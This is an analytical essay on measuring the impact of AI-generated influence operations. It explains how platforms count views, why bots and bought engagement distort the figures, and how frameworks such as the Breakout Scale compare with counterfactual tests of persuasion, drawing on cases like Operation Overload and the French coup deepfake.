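# Why engagement metrics are a weak proxy for the impact of AI-generated influence content, and how to measure impact better

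## What views, likes and shares record

An influence operation is an organised effort that relies at least partly on concealment to sway public or political debate. Governments, political groups and hired contractors run such operations on social media, and many now use generative AI to write the posts, make the videos or run the accounts. People assessing an operation's impact usually start with the views, likes, shares and comments that platforms display beside each post.

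In December 2025 an entirely AI-generated video on Facebook showed a television reporter in Paris announcing that a colonel had overthrown the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to heise online's *Fake news about coup*, an African head of state sent Macron a worried message, and Facebook refused a request to block the video, which by then had twelve million plays. Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) also gave a figure of more than 12 million, while Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’* put it above 16 million by the time the video's creator took it down. News Central's *Burkinabe Teen Has No Regrets Over Fake Coup Video* reported that the creator was a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who had learnt the techniques online. Nothing published so far points to an organised operation behind it.

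The twelve million figure is the number of plays on one platform, as that platform defines a play. It does not measure how many people saw the video, how many of them live in France, how many believed it was real, or what any of them did next. The only viewer whose reaction is on record, the head of state, accounts for perhaps one play.

### From the displayed count to harm

A view, which advertisers call an impression, is one recorded display or start of a piece of content under the platform's own counting rule. Engagement means recorded actions on the content, such as likes, shares and comments, and the phrase "engagement metrics" usually takes in view counts as well. Reach is the number of different people to whom a platform showed the content at least once. Frequency is the average number of views per person reached, so that

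views = reach × frequency.

Twelve million views of a video could come from twelve million people who each saw it once, or from three million who each saw it four times. Exposure means that a real person had the content in front of them, whether or not they reacted.

An effect is the difference between what people think or do after exposure and what they would have thought or done without it. Effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the exposure. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) base their whole argument on this comparison in *Maps Without Destinations?*, a note for a French business school's think tank. They argue that a view measures potential access to a message, not whether the message contributed to a decision. They count only changed behaviour as influence. The definition here also includes changed beliefs, because people can lose trust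 in an election well before anyone decides not to vote. Harm is damage to a person, group or institution that results from an effect or from other people's reaction to the operation.

A view count is easy to measure, so it serves as a proxy for impact, which is hard to measure. Seven stages connect the two: displayed count, human views, people reached, attention, belief, behaviour and harm. A post can reach any one of these stages without reaching the next.

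- From displayed count to human views: bots, paid accounts or coordinated accounts posing as independent people may have produced part of the count.
- From human views to people reached: the same person may have seen the content many times.
- From people reached to attention: the clip may have played while its viewer was already scrolling on.
- From attention to belief: a viewer may watch closely and spot the fake, or may have held the belief beforehand.
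- From belief to behaviour: people change their minds about many things and do nothing.
- From behaviour to harm: the action may damage nobody, or too few people may take it for the damage to matter.

Some harm can occur without most of these stages. A government that overreacts to a fake video can do damage even if hardly any ordinary viewers believed it. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin also point out that content with a small audience can have a strong effect when it spreads through people others trust, while a story that everybody sees may have little effect.

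A like or share from a real person is better evidence than a view that they noticed the content, because they had to press a button. They probably did notice it, but what they meant by the like or share is much less certain. *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025), from DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, describes a fake that had collected over two million views, more than 37,000 likes and more than 83,000 shares before its removal. DFRLab thought that worried Americans had helped the video to spread. A share count includes people who pass on a clip in alarm, in mockery or as a warning, as well as people who endorse it. The researchers learnt more from the comments, where some users plainly did not suspect a fake.

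### How the platforms count a view

X counts a view whenever a logged-in user views a post anywhere on the site. According to X's *About view counts*, authors who look at their own posts add to the count, and a person who opens the same post on the web and then on a phone may be counted twice. Views of posts embedded in other websites do not count. The same help page presents the figure as the "reach" of a user's posts, but it cannot measure reach if one person can add several views.

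TikTok publishes less about how it counts views. Winnin, a social-media analytics vendor, found no detailed official documentation for its article *What is considered a view for each platform* and relied on TikTok's advertising help, which defines a view as the video starting to play, excluding replays. TikTok's reporting tool for brands lists the share of views that lasted more than two seconds and more than six, so the total must include shorter ones. The tool also has an "engagement rate", which TikTok describes as the percentage of the audience who interacted but calculates by dividing the total of likes, comments and shares by views. A fan who likes, comments and shares is counted three times in the numerator, and someone who watches on five occasions can be counted five times in the denominator, so the result is not a percentage of any audience.

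YouTube has changed its rule for counting views the most. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the minimum watching time for Shorts, its short vertical videos, and began to count every start and every replay. Shibu (2025) reported in *‘Views May Be Higher’* that this brought YouTube into line with TikTok and Instagram. On 24 August 2026, YouTube (2026) extended first-frame counting to all formats, including long videos and live streams. A view is now counted when a long video autoplays on the home page or a preview starts because a cursor rests on the thumbnail, but not when the thumbnail is only displayed.

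YouTube still reports the stricter measure as "engaged views", which count people who click to watch or stay past the first seconds. Creators can see this number in their analytics, but researchers looking at the public page see only the looser count. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats*, a trade-press analysis, noted that YouTube had published neither the old thresholds nor an estimate of the increase, and had not mentioned restating earlier figures. Any growth in views between a campaign from early 2026 and one from that autumn may therefore be partly due to the new rule.

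YouTube's public view count combines ordinary views of a video with views of it as a paid advertisement, according to Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics*, so an operator with an advertising budget can raise the count openly. YouTube states in *How engagement metrics are counted* that it wants its metrics to come from humans, and that it may freeze a count or discard low-quality playbacks, such as one video streaming in several windows at once. The count can also be lower than the number of people who watched. PPC Land gives the example of three people in front of one television, who produce one view but add three to YouTube's newer estimate of unique reach.

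Facebook and Instagram have both used views as their main metric since November 2024. Meta's *Introducing Views to simplify content distribution metrics* (2024) defines views as the number of times a reel or video played or a photo or text post was on screen, including repeats. Someone who looked at a photo three times in a day used to generate one impression and now generates three views. *More Appearance than Reality?*, from the analytics vendor Fanpage Karma, compared the old and new figures for over 10,000 posts and found that views were 23 per cent higher than impressions for images and 50 per cent higher for reels.

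Meta uses other definitions elsewhere. Its *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a quarterly list of the most-seen posts in American feeds, counts a view only when the content covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. The report also estimates viewers from unique accounts, so a person who sees the same post once a day for a week counts as seven views but one viewer. Meta's *Get Insights using the Facebook Video API*, which is for software developers, lists video views that require three seconds of watching, or the whole clip if it is shorter. For paid video, the vendor Emplifi's documentation, *Video views (ADS)*, gives a threshold of three seconds for Facebook and Instagram, two seconds with half the video in view for X, and the start of play for TikTok.

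An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Someone posts the same four-second fake clip on every platform. Ines scrolls to it on her phone, watches it play through and start again, and moves on after five seconds. She spends four seconds on other posts, then scrolls back, sees the clip start again and leaves within a second.

| Counting rule | What Ines adds |
|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts, public views | 3 |
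| Facebook or Instagram reel, Views | 2 or 3 |
| TikTok, starts without replays | 2 |
| X, post views | 1 or 2 |
| Facebook, three-second video views | 1 |
| X, paid video views | 1 |
| People reached | 1 |

Some entries are uncertain because X says only that it may count repeat views, and Meta does not say whether a loop counts as a new play. If a million people behaved like Ines, the displayed totals would range from one million to three million for the same audience and the same attention. Many reports sum a campaign's views across platforms, which adds up units that do not match. A script that swiped as Ines did would produce the same counts wherever the platform failed to detect it.

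### Who relies on the counts

AI companies publish threat reports about customers who used their models for covert propaganda. They can read the prompts and the output but cannot see the audience, so they use public engagement counts to judge whether anyone noticed, and may then place the operation on a graded impact scale. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) opens with Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and links to the company's threat report of September 2026. Such material is strong evidence of what the operators intended, but it cannot show who read the result. Social media platforms instead use follower and engagement figures in their takedown reports to convey the size of a network they have removed.

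Public bodies use the counts to decide what deserves attention. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs an incident monitor with an entry on the French coup video, *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025). The entry's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", goes from 12 million views to "widespread misinformation". One foreign leader's alarm is on record, but the claim that the misinformation was widespread is inferred from the view count.

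A large count gives journalists a headline. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* reports that five false stories from the Russian operation Storm-1516 appeared in 38,877 posts with 55.8 million views between December 2024 and March 2025. In the previous four months, one story from the same operation had appeared in 938 posts with 845,000 views. Views rose about 66-fold and posts about 41-fold, while the average post went only from roughly 900 views to roughly 1,400. Most of the increase in views therefore came from the larger number of posts, which an operation can produce itself. When view counts are missing, reporters tend to cite the amount of content produced instead. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports 16 videos and at least eight posts on X, which establishes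 that the campaign existed but leaves its audience unknown.

Operators have the strongest reason to like big numbers, because they must persuade whoever pays them that the work succeeds. Leaked records from the Social Design Agency give a rare example. The agency is a Moscow company under American, EU and British sanctions, and one of the main actors behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitated the websites of established news media. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, examined a first set of the records in 2024. According to FinChannel's reprint of its report, the agency claimed in them that it had created a meme against the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which Elon Musk had shared on X and which gathered 86,000 reshares. Even if the agency did create the meme, the 86,000 reshares mostly reflect the size of Musk's following.

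A later leak came from a communications platform that Kremlin and agency employees both used. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report from June 2025 about a fake news video in which Zelenskyy had supposedly bought his mother a flat in the Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL does not say whether AI made the video. Agency staff estimated that the material could have reached 86 million views worldwide, 21 million of them among English speakers, and credited 19 "project contractors" with more than 10 million. Nobody has verified these figures. Two large posts still online show about 2 million and 1.5 million views.

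The 86 million figure is more than eight times what the report attributes to the contractors, and the words "could have" make it an upper limit rather than a measurement. RFE/RL does not name the report's recipients, so it is unclear whether a sponsor received it in that form. Either way, an analyst who cites such a figure repeats a contractor's account of its own work.

At Lund University, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) reviewed more than 3,000 leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* and concluded that observers had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact. They also found that the agency behind the campaign had exploited countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. Investigators therefore have reason to be careful with large numbers, because an inflated public estimate may help the operator more than it warns the public.

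### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes content cheaper to produce and accounts cheaper to run. A teenager without a newsroom can produce a convincing news bulletin, and an agency can publish many versions of one story and add up the views. The German Federal Foreign Office found that Doppelgänger used large language models to write both its articles and the social media posts that amplified them, so part of the apparent response came from the same source as the articles. Buying views and likes was already easy, but fluent comments in the local language make the purchase harder to detect.

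A chatbot can argue with one person for half an hour without adding to any public count of views or likes. NewsGuard's analysts found that leading chatbots readily repeated the Storm-1516 stories about France, and users who encounter false claims this way are not counted in the 55.8 million views. DiResta grants that the technology can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

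## Deciding what impact means

Anyone estimating impact should first write down the claim they are testing. People use "impact" to mean at least four things: that content spread, persuaded people, changed what they did, or damaged a target. A fake news clip from February 2025 shows why the choice matters. It carried the logo of E! News, an American entertainment channel, and alleged that USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, had paid film stars millions of dollars to visit Ukraine.

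| Claim | Meaning for the USAID clip | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The clip travelled beyond the accounts that planted it | Dated posts showing who shared it and where; an estimate of the real people reached |
| Persuasion | Viewers think worse of USAID or Ukraine than they would have without it | The opinions of similar people who did and did not see it |
| Behaviour | Viewers did something because of it, such as lobbying against aid | Records of the action, and the same comparison |
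| Damage | E! News lost its audience's trust, or fact-checkers lost working time | Evidence from the target, with grounds for blaming the clip |

An analyst can often use public posts to establish within a day or two that a clip has spread, but those posts are little help with the other three claims.

The claim also needs a unit, such as one post, one campaign or one year of activity. The clip was one of 135 items in *Stolen voices* (2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). ISD described the overall reach of the network behind them as limited. The German Marshall Fund's Alliance for Securing Democracy summarised the same study under a headline about the network's success. Both descriptions are fair, because ISD was describing all 135 items and the headline was about the best-performing one.

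### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually have to judge an operation while it is still running, before anyone has polled its audience or run an experiment on its messages. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposes a rating for that situation. It requires only data that other researchers can check and that are available as soon as a post goes up. Nimmo explained the scale at greater length in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

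The analyst asks how many communities the content reaches and how many platforms it is on. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include social media, newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities. The answers lead to one of six categories, which Nimmo modelled on those for tropical storms.

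- Category One: the content stays in one community on one platform. Nimmo's examples are bots that only repost one another, and a hyperpartisan Facebook page whose thousands of followers already agree with it.
- Category Two: the content is on several platforms but never leaves its original community, or it reaches several communities on a single platform. Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users usually ignored them. Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm, did the reverse in October 2019, when it put memes in front of gun-rights supporters, Black Lives Matter supporters and other American groups, all on Instagram.
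- Category Three: several communities share the content on several platforms. The Pizzagate and QAnon conspiracy theories both spent time here before the mainstream press covered them. Nimmo regards this as a tipping point, because reporters who follow social media are likely to notice.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the content uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets in an article about a backlash against Starbucks, and both came from Internet Research Agency accounts. An outlet need not endorse a claim for this to count, provided it brings the claim to a new audience.
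- Category Five: a celebrity or politician amplifies the content. Secondary Infektion jumped here from Category Two in 2019, when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented trade documents it had leaked.
- Category Six: the operation causes a response in policy, diplomacy or the physical world, or poses a credible risk of one. Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation called Indian Chronicles.

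Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate who repeats a false story will probably draw coverage from many outlets at once, and a pop star can spread it to people who don't follow the news.

The criteria for Category Six, the top category, changed between the two versions. In 2020 a call for violence was enough. By 2022 Nimmo required specific evidence of intent and apparent ability, and excluded generic threats. An analyst who gives a campaign a six should say which version they used.

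Nimmo calls the result "potential impact" and intends it as a guide to priorities. Investigators can quietly watch a Category One or Two operation while they work out who runs it. With a Category Three operation, Nimmo suggests telling the platforms first and holding off on telling the public, since publicity could push it into Category Four. Categories Five and Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as an advantage that analysts can rate an operation without measuring behaviour.

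This makes a low rating more informative than a high one. Posts that only bots saw cannot have persuaded the public, but a Category Five rating shows only that somebody famous passed the content on. The categories also rank operations without measuring how much they differ. Nimmo gives a five both to Corbyn's presentation, weeks before a general election, and to a Venezuelan foreign minister's retweet of a video from the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage.

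Category Six comes closest to measuring an effect, but assigning it requires a judgement about cause, and the scale includes no method for making one. Nimmo gives this rating to the storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021, which followed a sustained campaign of false claims about electoral fraud. Many people with large audiences had repeated those claims, and an analyst cannot tell from the rating how much responsibility any one source bears.

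AI companies now use the scale in their own threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform, built with Claude to manipulate elections in Malaysia, that ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official's account, and someone had requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's. Despite these numbers, Anthropic rated the campaign Category Two because it found no evidence that the content had broken out into authentic communities.

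Another rating in the same report is harder to defend. One person working alone in rural Bangladesh used Claude to write fabricated news in Bengali for livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Anthropic rated this Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond those accounts. Under Nimmo's definition, content on several platforms without a breakout belongs in Category Two. Readers of a threat report should check the reasons given for a rating before comparing it with anyone else's.

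### Scoring Operation Overload

The network behind the USAID clip is Operation Overload, which The Insider and others call Matryoshka. ISD collected 135 items that the network posted on X between January and March 2025. In these items, the network targeted ten countries in ten languages and impersonated more than 80 organisations. In roughly 40 per cent of the videos, the operators had added AI-generated speech to what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers.

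Most of the likes and shares came from a large bot network. On the posts whose interactions ISD reviewed, all the engagement arrived within a single minute, shortly after publication. ISD found its sample by searching for themes and countries that Russian operations often target, and X had deleted some posts before the analysts could record them. The failure rate in the sample, 134 out of 135, is therefore only a rough guide to the whole operation.

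The exception was the USAID clip, which passed 4.2 million views. ISD attributed this to a well-known conspiracy account and several high-profile accounts unconnected with the campaign, but did not name them. In their Washington Post report on the study, Oremus and Jiménez wrote that an anonymous right-leaning account with more than 700,000 followers posted the clip on 5 February, and that Elon Musk then reposted it to his 220 million followers. Donald Trump Jr. later shared it too, according to Meduza's *Elon Musk and Trump Jr. repost fake E! News video about USAID* (2025).

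Nimmo advises treating a long campaign as a series of moments and rating each one. The 134 failures fit Category Two because the operation often posted the same content on X, Telegram and Bluesky, and most of the response came from bots. The clip fits Category Five because a celebrity and a president's son amplified it. Operation Overload can fairly be described as mainly a Category Two operation in early 2025, with one Category Five moment.

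The US government's dismantling of USAID does not justify giving the clip a six, because the decision came before the clip. Oremus and Jiménez describe the repost as part of a run of hostile posts by Musk after his cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, had begun taking the agency apart. The clip might have hardened support for the decision, but that is a claim about persuasion, and nobody has published the evidence to test it.

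Any such test would have to separate the clip's effect from that of a lot of similar material. Allauigan, Chi and colleagues, writing for the Philippine news site PressOne, collected 167 posts on X that attacked USAID between November 2024 and March 2025. The posts had 1.69 billion views, and Musk accounted for 98.7 per cent of the engagement. The clip's 4.2 million views are equal to about a quarter of one per cent of the posts' views. Someone who saw the clip and disliked USAID may well have seen Musk's own posts first.

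The view count depends on who is counting. The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* reported more than 13 million views for the video and another 12 million for a thread summarising it, then called the total a "reach" of over 25 million. That total counts views, and the number of people reached may be much smaller. If everyone who read the thread had also watched the video, the two together would have reached at most about 13 million people. The gap between 13 million and ISD's 4.2 million is also unexplained, though the two organisations may have counted different copies of the clip or counted on different days.

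The operators may have considered the clip a success. Joseph Bodnar of ISD told the Post that one video in a hundred gaining traction would count as a win, and cheap AI production makes it easier to keep trying. The network does not seem to have repeated that success in the following three months. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covered some 300 accounts and found no notable response from real users to the posts still online. X had by then removed 73 per cent of the sampled posts, up from 20 per cent in the first quarter. Publicity can give a failing campaign an audience it could not find itself, and ISD recommended that researchers report on the operation in future only if real users respond in notable numbers, its tactics change, or large datasets reveal patterns that help platforms and users detect it.

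### Measures of reach and measures of harm

Nimmo's scale is for operations, while EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation, built its Impact-Risk Index for single hoaxes. The analyst scores a hoax on how widely it has circulated, how much engagement it has drawn, its languages and formats, whether mainstream media have picked it up, who has spread it, whether it calls for action, and whether it has had offline effects. Check First, a Finnish company, has turned the index into a free online calculator.

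EU DisinfoLab updated the index in 2025 to account for AI. The new version covers deepfakes, large-scale machine translation, accounts and influencer personas run by AI, and automatic replies written in real time to stimulate engagement. These are good reasons to expect a hoax to travel further, but they describe the operator's tools. A hoax that software has translated into ten languages may have readers in only one. Automatic replies also raise the engagement figures that the analyst has to score. Unless someone removes those replies first, the same bots can make a hoax look more dangerous in two ways, through their presence and through the engagement they add.

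EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares the index and the Breakout Scale with four other frameworks. EU DisinfoLab published three of the six, so it is partly reviewing its own work. ABCDE is a general scheme for describing a disinformation case, and its last two letters stand for degree and effect. DISARM is a shared catalogue of manipulators' techniques and possible responses. The CIB Detection Tree is a guide to recognising "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", the platforms' term for networks of accounts that mislead people about who is behind them.

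| Framework | Signs of reach | Signs of harm | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDE | Spread across platforms, media and languages | Polarisation, discredited institutions, risks to health, safety and freedoms | Balanced |
| DISARM | Message reach and engagement | Changed knowledge, attitudes or behaviour | Balanced |
| CIB Detection Tree | Audience and interaction counts | Effects on targets, polarisation | Mostly reach |
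| Breakout Scale | Platforms, communities, media, celebrities | Policy response, concrete action, call for violence | Mostly reach |
| Impact-Risk Index | Circulation, engagement, language, format, media, spreaders | Calls to action, offline effects | Heavily reach |
| Response-Impact Framework | Reduced amplification | Greater awareness and resilience | Success of countermeasures |

The frameworks that give harm equal weight provide the least guidance on measuring it. EU DisinfoLab found that only the Breakout Scale and the Impact-Risk Index come with specific indicators, scores and thresholds. The other four list what an analyst should look for but don't specify how to measure it. No framework contains a clear procedure for assessing changes in belief and attitude, so an analyst who reports having "applied DISARM" to assess a campaign's effect on attitudes still has to explain how.

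EU DisinfoLab also distinguishes potential impact from effective impact, and concludes that most of the frameworks blur the two. Effective impact means actions or changes of attitude that result from a false story, and establishing it often takes research with human subjects. Researchers infer potential impact from digital traces such as views, engagement and spread across platforms or languages, assuming that wider circulation and more engagement mean a greater threat. That assumption may be reasonable for deciding what to look at first, but it needs testing before anyone uses it to say what a campaign achieved.

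### A grade from engagement alone

Rushing and Xu (2025), in *Quantifying the Engagement Effectiveness of Cyber Cognitive Attacks*, dispense with communities, media and harm, and calculate a score from public counts:

E = (0.1 × views + 0.3 × likes + 0.7 × comments + 1.0 × shares) ÷ number of posts

Grades rise from F (failure), for a score of 2 or less, to A+ ("viral"), at 10,000 points. An operator could get an A+ with one post by buying 100,000 views for it.

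The three worked examples show how much the grade depends on which counts are visible. An Instagram post praising a Chinese bridge and tunnel link had 37,908 likes and 650 comments, which gave it 11,827 points and an A+. For a YouTube account with 106 videos, Rushing and Xu used only the 86.6 million views and arrived at about 81,700, eight times the score that counts as viral. A Facebook video from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, with 137 reactions, 7 comments and 6 shares, scored 52 and got a C. That calculation left out views, and just 1,000 of them would have added 100 points and raised the grade to a B.

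Operation Overload shows how an average hides the difference between one hit and steady success. If we count only views, 4.2 million across 135 items give the operation a score of about 3,100, an A or "excellent". The Insider's figure of 25 million views would raise the score above 18,000, which is "viral". The operation gets these grades even though 134 of its items drew little attention.

Rushing and Xu call the weights approximations that nobody has fitted to psychological or behavioural outcomes, and they acknowledge that bots or hyperactive accounts could inflate a score. A more serious problem is their definition of an effective attack, which covers exposure to a message "even for a split second" on the way to the attacker's objectives. They treat visible interactions as evidence of success and require no particular reaction from the viewer. A high score therefore always counts as success,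 so the metric cannot show whether a widely viewed campaign worked. It can still flag posts for human review, which is one of the uses they propose.

### The demand for a counterfactual

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin count only changed behaviour as influence, so they would not accept any of these scores as a measure of it. They ask the analyst to name a target behaviour before measuring anything, such as clicking a link, joining a boycott, refusing an official instruction, or slowing down a public decision. The analyst then estimates how often people would have done it without the campaign. In their account, a person must not only notice and believe the message but also find it compatible with their loyalties, think that others are acting likewise, and be able to act without giving up too much.

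They draw a comparison with computer security, where nobody would measure an intrusion's damage to a business by counting data packets. They apply the same standard to responses to influence content. If a government answers a false story and the story fades, the answer may have worked, but attention may also have shifted to other news, or a platform may have closed the accounts spreading the story. The government cannot credit its answer without an estimate of what would have happened if it had kept quiet.

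This definition of proof is hard to fault, but meeting it takes time and is often not feasible. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin acknowledge that officials decide under pressure with incomplete data, and that control groups are rarely available. For the USAID clip, an analyst would have needed a record of opinions from before 5 February, comparable people who had not seen the clip, and a way to separate the clip's effect from that of Musk's other posts. Newsrooms had to decide within hours whether to report on the clip, long before anyone could have done such a study. Persuasion experiments can supply part of the answer later, or in advance for a similar message, but seldom on the day an investigator has to assess a new post.

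Nimmo's scale and the counterfactual test therefore suit different decisions. An investigator with leads on two operations can use the scale to decide now which to pursue. A ministry that wants to say a campaign shifted votes, or that its own response prevented this, should wait for the results of the counterfactual test. A quick rating made to set priorities is misused when a later reader cites it as a finding about effects.

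### Operations that do not seek a large audience

Nimmo's scale works best for operators who want their content to spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) describes an operator who apparently did not want this. The operator was a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries and ran over a hundred fake personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post by somebody else. None of the content went viral. Anthropic judged that the operator wanted long-term engagement, with personas promoting moderate political views.

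The personas engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts, but that figure counts the real people they approached, not how many replied or even noticed. A persona that spends months commenting in a community is already inside it, so there may never be a breakout for an analyst to record.

Anthropic concluded that investigators need additional ways to evaluate operations built on "relationship building and community integration". *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML, takes up that suggestion by adding three things to the analysis: conversations between individual people and AI systems, the integration of fake personas into communities, and information inherent to the models. The last would presumably include a false claim that a chatbot has absorbed from its training data and repeats to users.

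All three are real gaps in a scale that depends on public posts, but the evidence for them is much harder to obtain. AI companies hold the conversations, and outsiders can see only some of the signs of integration, such as real users who answer a persona repeatedly, invite it into private groups or take up its arguments. Analysts also risk explaining failure away, because a persona that has quietly won people's trust can have as few views as one that everybody ignores. An analyst who says an operation did not need virality should be able to point to something else it achieved.

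### Large audiences without a known political aim

In the opposite case, a network has a very large audience but no established political purpose. In March 2026, DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* described 26 linked channels that published synthetic news in English and Russian. They had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over thirty times the 55.8 million views that NewsGuard counted for the Storm-1516 stories about France. The videos mixed real events with invented ones, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv.

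The channels changed subject together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025 to Ukraine, and some of them later to Iran. DFRLab thought the pattern was consistent with testing which conflicts drew the most engagement. It also saw advertisements running on the videos, but could not establish whether the owners received any of the revenue. Profit is therefore a likelier motive than loyalty to a cause, but it is not proven.

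One channel accounted for more than a billion of the 1.8 billion views. Some of the channels were years old, the oldest dating from 2007, and DFRLab suspected that their owners had converted them to AI news only in 2025, so part of the total may come from earlier content. On this evidence, the network would score at most a two on the Breakout Scale, because DFRLab traced it on a single platform, but it would very probably count as viral many times over under Rushing and Xu's formula.

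These channels are an influence operation only if their owners meant to sway public debate, and hiding their use of AI does not by itself show that they did. But somebody who believed the Mykolaiv story has a false picture of the war whatever the channel's owner wanted, and an analyst can test viewers for that belief without knowing the motive.

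## How fake activity enters the counts

Bots can add to view counts because platforms' published rules mostly concern what appeared on a screen, regardless of who or what viewed it. On X, a program signed in to an account is a logged-in user, so its views can count. Platforms try to filter out such activity but disclose little about how well their filters work. Fake engagement also includes views and actions from paid or coordinated accounts. Outsiders usually cannot tell how many of a post's likes are fake, though someone who bought the likes can.

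### Buying fake engagement as a test

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has tested platforms this way in most years since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The team registered four accounts on each of seven platforms and published 126 posts on non-political subjects, some written by hand and some generated with AI. They bought engagement for the posts from commercial providers and received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts. They monitored the engagement for four weeks, and after five weeks they checked which of the fake accounts still existed.

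| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement still displayed after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their activity visible. Bluesky deleted more than half of them, but its counts did not fall. On TikTok, almost all the accounts remained, but at least a sixth of their engagement disappeared. Platforms can evidently delete fake accounts without removing their engagement from the counts, or the reverse.

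Looking for bots can therefore miss most of the fake activity in a count. Suppose a VKontakte post received 1,000 fake likes, each from a different account, and followed the averages in the table. About a month later, about 700 of the likes would remain, but only about 40 of the accounts. An analyst who subtracted the likes of the remaining accounts would leave about 660 fake likes in the total. A platform's announcement that it has taken down a network also isn't evidence that the network's likes and views are gone.

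Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report TikTok's remaining engagement as 83.13 per cent in their text and 68.13 per cent in their table. They group TikTok with Instagram as a weaker performer than Facebook and VKontakte, which makes sense only with the higher figure. But they also list TikTok among the three platforms that improved most overall, which fits the lower figure better, because a fall to 83.13 per cent would be an improvement only slightly larger than Instagram's or Facebook's. One figure is probably a typing error, so anyone who cites the result should give both.

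The team's main finding is that platforms removed 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024. This is the unweighted average of the seven percentages in the table, not the share of the 30,011 accounts that disappeared. The engagement figures combine likes, comments, shares and views, so X's 43 per cent can't be applied to a view count. The orders were also small, averaging just under 800 items per post, and a platform's filters may treat a sudden delivery of 200,000 views differently.

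A count also depends on when it is taken. In 2024 about 96 per cent of the fake engagement arrived within 72 hours of the order, but in 2025 the average was 76.5 per cent. The count on a post could therefore rise between the first day and the end of the first week, then fall by the end of the month, without any change in its real audience. Complaints can also change the count. When the team showed TikTok a sample of the posts, the fake activity disappeared from those posts but stayed on the rest. A researcher who compares a publicised post with similar posts that got less publicity may be comparing a corrected count with an uncorrected one.

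Finding bots under a post does not identify who paid for them, because the same account can work for many customers. The accounts in the test mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial offers, but some also reposted attacks on the Democratic Party, followed Indian politicians or promoted videos of Chinese missiles. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that the increase in Chinese military themes may reflect rising demand, but acknowledge that their experiment cannot establish the cause.

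### Real views with fake comments

The same team ran a second test with advertisements on five platforms, leaving out VKontakte and Bluesky. They placed AI-generated posts through fake advertising accounts, spent €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then spent €121 on fake comments for the same posts and received 17,442.

The report's summary gives €252 as the cost of the advertising test, but a later passage gives it as the cost of the engagement on the 126 ordinary posts. These sums of €130 and €121 add up to €251, so the figure almost certainly belongs to the advertising test, with a euro lost in rounding. The report doesn't make clear how much the team spent on the ordinary posts, and the claim that €252 bought about 100,000 fake interactions should not be repeated.

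The team expected the advertising views, unlike its other purchases, to come "naturally", because the platform itself shows advertisements to its users. Many or most of the viewers may have been real people, even though the advertiser was fake. The comments that the team ordered for the advertisements came from bots. More than three times the number ordered arrived on Instagram, but only about a quarter arrived on X, about a fifth on YouTube, less than one per cent on Facebook and none on TikTok. An analyst who found the bots in the comments and dismissed the views as well could miss a large real audience.

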